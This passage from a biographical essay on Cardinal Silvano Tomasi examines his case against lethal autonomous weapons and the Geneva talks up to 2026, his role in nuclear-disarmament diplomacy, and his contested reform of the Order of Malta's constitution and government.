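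Governments could close part of this gap by making the state liable whatever went wrong and by requiring weapons to record what they do. Those records might be better evidence than a frightened soldier's memory. The argument therefore supports strict liability at least as well as a ban. But liability mostly means compensation, and convicting someone of a war crime usually requires proof of what that person knew or intended.

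### Easier wars and unpredictable weapons

Tomasi also argued that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start. The deaths of a country's own soldiers hurt its government politically, which makes it reluctant to go to war, and weapons that keep soldiers out of danger remove much of that reluctance. He accepted that governments may legitimately protect their forces, but it is difficult to say which kinds of protection go too far, because the same argument counts against armour, aircraft and long-range missiles. It also counts against interventions he supported. Three months after the May 2014 speech, he argued for force to protect people from Islamic State, and governments probably joined that campaign more readily because they could fight much of it from the air.

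Abi Ghanem and his colleague Stefano Saldi, in their editorial for the volume edited by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, argued that armies look for an enemy's weak point, which is always human life. They rejected the hope some people have that robots would fight only other robots, because a side that lost its machines, or could not afford them, would attack people instead.

Tomasi expected that large states would develop autonomous weapons, others would copy them, and the inventors would soon lose their advantage, as had happened with crossbows and drones. This was his answer to governments that felt they had to build the weapons before a rival did. Part of his prediction has come true, since drones and systems with AI are now in general use in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). He was less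 prescient in thinking that complex autonomous weapons were probably out of reach for smaller states and armed groups. The mission corrected this in 2015, when it warned that terrorists could arm cheap civilian robots. Proliferation is a reason to reach an agreement early, but it also makes agreement harder, because inspectors would struggle to check a ban if a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

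His last main argument was that nobody should use a weapon without an assurance that it will never do what its user has forbidden, and that nobody can give this assurance for a complex program, partly because of bugs and hackers and partly because of logical limits on what anyone can prove about programs. The mission probably had in mind the mathematical result that no single method can work out how every possible program will behave. Engineers can still prove that a particular program has a particular property, as they do for some aircraft and railway systems, so the point is weaker than it seems. But they cannot do the same for everything that might happen in a crowded street. Armies also arm soldiers, whom nobody can predict completely. The mission would have to answer that a soldier, unlike a machine, can be responsible for an unexpected act.

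### What machines can do now

Several of these arguments depend on claims about what machines cannot do, and AI has improved greatly since 2015. The mission thought of a program as something that follows rules, and asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules for a good reason. Today's leading AI systems learn from vast numbers of examples instead of following a list of rules written by engineers. They can explain the purpose of a law, argue for an exception to it and weigh considerations that have no common unit, so it is no longer plausible that interpretation itself is beyond any machine. Only testing could settle whether a system that fits on a drone can do this reliably in smoke and under jamming, while an enemy tries to fool it.

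The worry about predictability has grown since then, because nobody can predict everything a trained system will do by reading its code. An army may have to choose between simple software it can check thoroughly and a trained system with better judgement that is harder to check.

Empathy is harder to test, because a machine's behaviour, however good, could not prove or disprove that it felt anything. In 2015 the mission foresaw that machines might detect emotions and imitate concern, but it argued that real empathy means being touched by another person's misery.

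Other claims in Tomasi's case do not depend on the limits of machines. Even an accurate weapon may make a government more willing to start a war or make it easier for an official to escape blame. The moral claim that a human being should make the decision to end a life doesn't depend on accuracy either. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), takes this line. Its writer objects that the person who authorises an attack by such a weapon "is never made to look the killing in the eye", and thinks that talk of acceptable risk hides what is at stake. Better machines would not remove this objection, so it is the part of Tomasi's case that has held up best. Catholics still disagree about the policy that should follow. Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, describes being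 torn between faith and profession.

### The talks after Tomasi

Ivan Jurkovič, Tomasi's successor, went further in a speech on 11 April 2016, which is reproduced in Vatican Radio's *Permanent Observer*. He urged the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to take "a courageous decision" and prohibit the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons systems. He said governments had usually banned weapons only after a disaster and should act first this time. He left out Tomasi's distinction between autonomy and loss of control.

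The mission's new working paper was more nuanced. It judged a weapon by how closely people supervise it, how well they know the place where it operates, and how predictable it is. It also accepted for the sake of argument that machines might learn to tell combatants from civilians, and based more of its legal case on proportionality.

In December 2021, the Holy See submitted another paper, on turning ethical concerns into working rules. Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban* (2024) lists it among the references for a later speech. The Holy See also proposed an international organisation for AI in 2021, according to InfoVaticana.

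Ettore Balestrero, the observer in Geneva since 2023, asked in August 2024 for a legally binding treaty and an immediate moratorium until governments agreed on one. Catholic News Agency's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (2024) reports his statement that human moral judgement "cannot be replicated by any set of algorithms". Tomasi had told the same forum ten years earlier that such judgement was "more than simply a collection of algorithms". In October 2025 the Holy See (2025) backed the UN Secretary-General's call for governments to conclude a treaty banning LAWS by 2026.

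The position has since gained papal backing. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) wrote that decisions to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", a passage quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). In late October he urged governments about to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban, according to Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026). By contrast, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told the armed forces in January to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into their planning, as Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reported.

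The Holy See took a new paper to the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it asked for a moratorium on all LAWS and a specific prohibition on those that "target human beings" or that could be expected to kill or injure people by accident. A treaty would regulate the rest. The mission's test for unacceptable weapons in 2015 had been loss of control, whereas the new test is mainly whom or what the weapon attacks, which is closer to Tomasi's worry in 2014 about machines "actually engaging human targets". The Holy See also warned in the paper that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and cause a rapid escalation.

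In August the Red Cross welcomed a draft report by the CCW's expert group because it reflected areas where governments had come to agree (ICRC, *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). But the group adopted a much weaker version in September, Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At the November conference a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and in the early hours of 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled content or legal status. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also reports that the treaty's 128 members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

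Løvold, who favours binding rules, thinks that governments will now have to pursue them outside the CCW, as they did with cluster munitions.

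## What has he done since leaving Geneva in 2016?

On 9 April 2016, less than two months after Tomasi left Geneva, Pope Francis made him a member of the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace, according to the Vatican's official biography. That August, Francis decided to merge the council with three others, which dealt with migrants, health care workers and the pope's charitable giving. The new body was called the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development (a dicastery is a department of the Roman Curia). *Instituting the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development* (Pope Francis, 2016) put the Ghanaian cardinal Peter Turkson in charge of it from 1 January 2017.

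The Council of Cardinals, a small group that advised Francis on reforming the Curia, made the recommendation, according to the introduction to Pope Francis's *Statutes of the Dicastery to Promote Integral Human Development*. The old councils' work overlapped, since a refugee who fell ill in a war zone could concern all four. Francis kept the migrants' section under his own direction for the time being, as he told the Curia that December in his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis* (2016).

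Tomasi's task was to help combine the offices, including the migrants' council, where he had been secretary for seven years. Christiansen's profile in *America* repeats a story that Francis told Tomasi he had "full authority" but could not fire anyone. The profile dates the assignment to 2015 and mentions only three offices, but the Vatican's documents show that there were four and that the merger began in 2016.

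The Berkley Center's *Silvano Maria Tomasi* describes him as a former secretary of the Dicastery, which would make him its second-in-command, but the Vatican biography lists him only as a member. Members of a Curial department usually advise it and don't run it from day to day. Bruno-Marie Duffé was the Dicastery's secretary until August 2021, according to Exaudi's *Sister Alessandra Smerilli Fills Multiple Posts* (2021). The mistake may come from Tomasi's old title at the migrants' council.

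### From tolerating nuclear weapons to condemning them

Tomasi's work on nuclear disarmament began while he was still in Geneva. He led the Holy See's delegations to conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013 and in Nayarit, Mexico, and Vienna in 2014. The conferences were about what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether hospitals and relief agencies could cope with even one in a city, whereas earlier arms talks had mostly been about numbers of warheads and the balance between the great powers. Campaigners against cluster munitions had also based their case on the injuries the weapons caused.

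The conferences prepared the way for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in New York in July 2017. It forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Holy See voted for it and ratified it that September, on the first day it could. America describes helping to "shepherd" the treaty through the UN as a highlight of Tomasi's diplomatic career. But he had left his UN post more than a year before the negotiations, so his clearest contribution was to the earlier conferences. Christiansen also co-edited a book on the subject with papers from the Vatican's conference, so he knew the work well but was not a detached observer.

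Tomasi and Turkson organised a conference in November 2017. There, Pope Francis told diplomats, campaigners and Nobel peace laureates that the threat to use nuclear weapons, and "their very possession", should be firmly condemned.

This went further than the Church had gone during the Cold War. In 1982 John Paul II told the UN that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable", as long as it was a step towards disarmament and not an end in itself. The American bishops took much the same position in 1983, with strict conditions. A Catholic officer could therefore serve on a missile submarine with a fairly clear conscience while governments were seriously trying to disarm, but Francis's words left much less room for that.

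One reading of the change is that the principle stayed the same, but the nuclear powers had not met John Paul's condition, because they were modernising their arsenals more than three decades later. The other is that possession is wrong whatever the owner plans to do about disarmament. Francis called possession immoral in Hiroshima in 2019, which fits the second reading better, though he did not specify what a government should do with its warheads in the meantime.

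The moral case against possession rests on how deterrence works. A threat deters only if the other side believes it, so a government has to train people to carry out an attack that could kill hundreds of thousands of civilians. If that attack would always be wrong, it is hard to see how it could be right to stay permanently ready to carry it out.

Defenders of deterrence reply that this readiness is meant to prevent any attack. When the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said that they did not intend to join it and that deterrence had been essential to peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years. A government that disarmed alone would also leave its people open to blackmail by a government that was still armed. This objection is awkward for Tomasi, who argued in 2014 that there is a duty to protect people from aggressors, by force if necessary.

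The great powers have had a long peace, but there is no way to test whether nuclear weapons caused it. Deterrence also has to work every time, including during a false alarm. Defenders of deterrence have a stronger point about unilateral disarmament, and Tomasi's position partly allows for it. After the Vatican conference he wrote that the Holy See supported dialogue with the nuclear-armed states, whose commitment "remains crucial" to further progress. None of these nine states has joined the treaty, so it has not yet removed any warheads.

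### A cardinal at 80

On 24 October 2020 Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify the ban treaty, enough for it to take effect the following January. On 25 October Francis announced that Tomasi would become a cardinal. He received the rank on 28 November, with San Nicola in Carcere in Rome as his titular church.

Francis had not told him why, but Tomasi offered Wooden two guesses. The pope might have wanted to "give a shoutout" to the Scalabrinians, a small order whose work with migrants matched one of his priorities, or to draw attention to multilateral diplomacy.

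Cardinals lose their vote in papal elections when they turn 80, and Tomasi had turned 80 thirteen days before the announcement. The appointment was therefore mainly an honour, although older cardinals can still advise the pope and join the discussions before a conclave. Tomasi could not vote when the cardinals elected Leo XIV in May 2025.

In October 2020 he met online with a group of experts who promoted nuclear disarmament, and he was working on the English version of his book about Scalabrini and Cabrini. He had retired from diplomacy by then, and a few days before the American presidential election he gave Wooden his own impressions of the country's politics. He said Donald Trump's "America first" policy had created "a sense of suspicion" abroad, even about American aid, and people wondered whether the motive was generosity or "the ambition to control". When he was a student, he said,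 people had felt they could rely on America in an emergency.

### The Order of Malta

Two days after that interview appeared, Francis gave him a much harder assignment involving the Sovereign Military Order of Malta, a Catholic religious order with roots in a medieval hospital in Jerusalem. The Order has no territory, but it issues passports, exchanges ambassadors with more than 100 states and has observer status at the UN. It runs medical and relief work in 120 countries. Most of its roughly 13,500 members are lay people. Only the professed knights take vows of poverty, chastity and obedience, and the Grand Master, who heads the Order, must be one of them. According to The Pillar, there were 38 professed knights in early 2022, fewer than 20 of them under 70.

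Tomasi had already dealt with a dispute inside the Order of Malta. In December 2016 the Grand Master, Matthew Festing, forced out the Grand Chancellor, Albrecht von Boeselager, who was in effect the Order's foreign minister, over contraceptives that one of its aid programmes had distributed. Francis set up a five-member commission, including Tomasi, to look into the dismissal. Festing objected that this was an internal matter for a sovereign body. In January 2017 he resigned at the pope's request, and Boeselager got his job back.

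Money was another source of suspicion, because Festing had not at first known about a $118 million bequest held in a Swiss fund. In the National Catholic Register's *Cardinal Tomasi Discusses the Reforms to the Order of Malta* (2022), Tomasi said that he knew the fund's administrator well, that the commission had explained the money to a court in Geneva, and that "the money was clean". That answers the question of where the money came from, but leaves open whether someone who knew the administrator was the best person to look into the matter.

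Tomasi became the pope's special delegate to the Sovereign Order of Malta on 1 November 2020, replacing Angelo Becciu, who had lost his Vatican posts over a financial scandal. Becciu had supervised the Order's reform as the pope's delegate from February 2017 to October 2020, according to the Maltese Association of the Order of Malta's *Archbishop Silvano Tomasi new Special Delegate to the Sovereign Order of Malta* (2020), although *America* credits Tomasi with supervising it in 2017.

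Pope Francis (2020), in *Letter of His Holiness Pope Francis to Cardinal-elect Silvano Maria Tomasi*, asked Tomasi to work with the Order's leaders as they updated its constitution and legal code, and made him the pope's only spokesman in dealings with the Order. In October 2021 Pope Francis gave him much broader powers in *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Special Delegate*. Tomasi could now take over parts of the Order's ordinary government, override its constitution if necessary, and settle its internal conflicts with the pope's own authority. He could also call a General Chapter (the assembly that elects the Order's government), decide who would attend, and approve the new constitution.

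### The dispute over sovereignty

A draft of that constitution, leaked in January 2022, described the Order as a "subject" of the Holy See and let the pope veto the choice of a Grand Master and any change to the constitution. Senior knights feared that other states would stop treating the Order as sovereign if its constitution placed it under another power. Without that status, it could lose the passports and embassies that help its relief teams enter war zones.

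Boeselager said the draft and the way Tomasi's group had produced it endangered the Order's sovereignty, and he withdrew from the working group. Tomasi answered in a letter on 20 January that the Order's sovereignty would be "totally preserved" (quoted in The Pillar's *Order of Malta sovereignty will be ‘totally preserved,’ Tomasi promises*). He also complained that the president of the German association had circulated a provisional text without permission.

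He gave a fuller answer to the National Catholic Register a few days later. He said the draft no longer contained the word "subject", which had come from a 1953 ruling by a tribunal of cardinals. He also said that the Order had a "functional sovereignty", which existed to help it serve the poor and sick, and that popes had always approved its constitution. He compared the Order to the United Nations, which also has no territory or population.

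The comparison with the UN works for territory, but the knights were worried that a single government could approve or veto their choice of leader, and no government has that power over the UN's. The 1953 ruling is a better argument, because states kept exchanging ambassadors with the Order for decades afterward. Still, a foreign ministry can more easily ignore a ruling by cardinals in Rome than a sentence in the Order's own constitution.

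Tomasi also thought that the Order's religious character was at risk. Some members wanted it to become almost a secular aid organisation, and he argued that this would take away the reason most of its volunteers had joined. But he proposed dropping the rule that a Grand Master must come from a noble family, and giving more say to countries with many members, as American knights had asked.

Marwan Sehnaoui, head of the Lebanese association, complained that Tomasi had excluded him from the January meeting on the reform. Catholic News Agency reported that some knights then appealed to Francis, who suspended Tomasi's special powers and held two meetings with both sides. In June the Order's acting head, Marco Luzzago, died suddenly. Before the funeral, Francis appointed the Canadian lawyer John Dunlap to replace him and restored Tomasi's powers. The Holy See (2022) said that Dunlap and Tomasi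 would prepare the General Chapter together.

Tomasi used the powers quickly. On 25 July he and Dunlap named professed knights to run several of the Order's grand priories, its old regional branches, whose heads are normally elected. The knights who objected said he had not consulted the Order's government, the Sovereign Council, and some called his style "dictatorial". They feared he would choose the members of the General Chapter to give his draft a "false" majority. They also doubted that fewer than forty mostly elderly men should have so much control over relief work built up by thousands of lay members.

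The complaint that Tomasi exceeded his instructions is hard to sustain, because the pope's October 2021 letter let him override the constitution and set the chapter's rules. The knights' real disagreement was with the pope for giving him those powers. Their worry about who would run the relief work is more persuasive, because taking a vow of poverty doesn't prepare someone to manage a hospital. Tomasi had told the Register that he saw no conflict between competence and religious commitment, and that people with professional skills would have a place in the government.

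### The new constitution

In January Tomasi had expected the Sovereign Council to vote on the constitution before it went to the pope for approval. Instead, Francis issued it by decree on 3 September 2022, dissolved the council and appointed a provisional one. Vatican News' *Pope promulgates new Constitution of the Order of Malta* reported that the decree cited the 1953 ruling and stated that the Order lacks the powers of a sovereign entity "in the full sense of the word". Tomasi had removed the offending word from the draft, but the decree expressed much the same idea.

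Tomasi and Dunlap presided over the General Chapter, which met in Rome in January 2023 with 111 members. According to the Order of Malta's *The Extraordinary Chapter General elected the Sovereign Council* (2023), it elected a Sovereign Council for six years and kept all four senior officials whom Francis had appointed in September. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Participants* (2023), Francis took this as a sign that the officials had won the members' confidence. They may have, but the result is weaker evidence of this because Tomasi had the power to decide who took part.

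The professed knights also reached a compromise on whether they had to live in a community. Those who had taken vows without expecting to do so would be exempt, but new ones would not. The Order decided to reopen a novitiate, where new members train.

In May 2023 an assembly of 99 voters elected Dunlap as Grand Master for ten years, and he took his oath in front of Tomasi. The Catholic Herald noted that he was the first Grand Master not elected for life and the first who was not an aristocrat. The Daily Compass credited the Order's new government with pulling it out of a five-year "quagmire". It wrote that Tomasi and Cardinal Gianfranco Ghirlanda, a canon lawyer who helped write the constitution, had contributed decisively to Francis's trust in that government. The Order still exchanges ambassadors with more than 100 states, so the worst fears about its diplomacy have not come true. But it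 has less freedom to govern itself than the objectors wanted.

### Is he still the pope's delegate?

Francis's 2022 decree confirmed Tomasi's powers as Special Delegate only until the end of the General Chapter, which closed in late January 2023. The day after it was due to close, Francis thanked him for all his work. Some biographies still list him as Special Delegate, and the College of Cardinals Report's *Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, C.S* gives his term as "2020-present".

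Tomasi kept his title somewhat longer than his powers. The Order of Malta still called him the pope's Special Delegate in June 2023, when Francis appointed Ghirlanda as its patron, the cardinal who represents the pope to the Order. That month, the Catholic Herald's *Pope replaces Cardinal Burke with Italian Jesuit as patron* (2023) referred to Tomasi as "the most recent special delegate". With the constitution finished, a Grand Master elected and a new patron in place, his mission was almost certainly over by then, even if the Vatican never formally announced its end.

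Tomasi turned 86 in October 2026. He remains a cardinal, and his membership of the Dicastery has ended.
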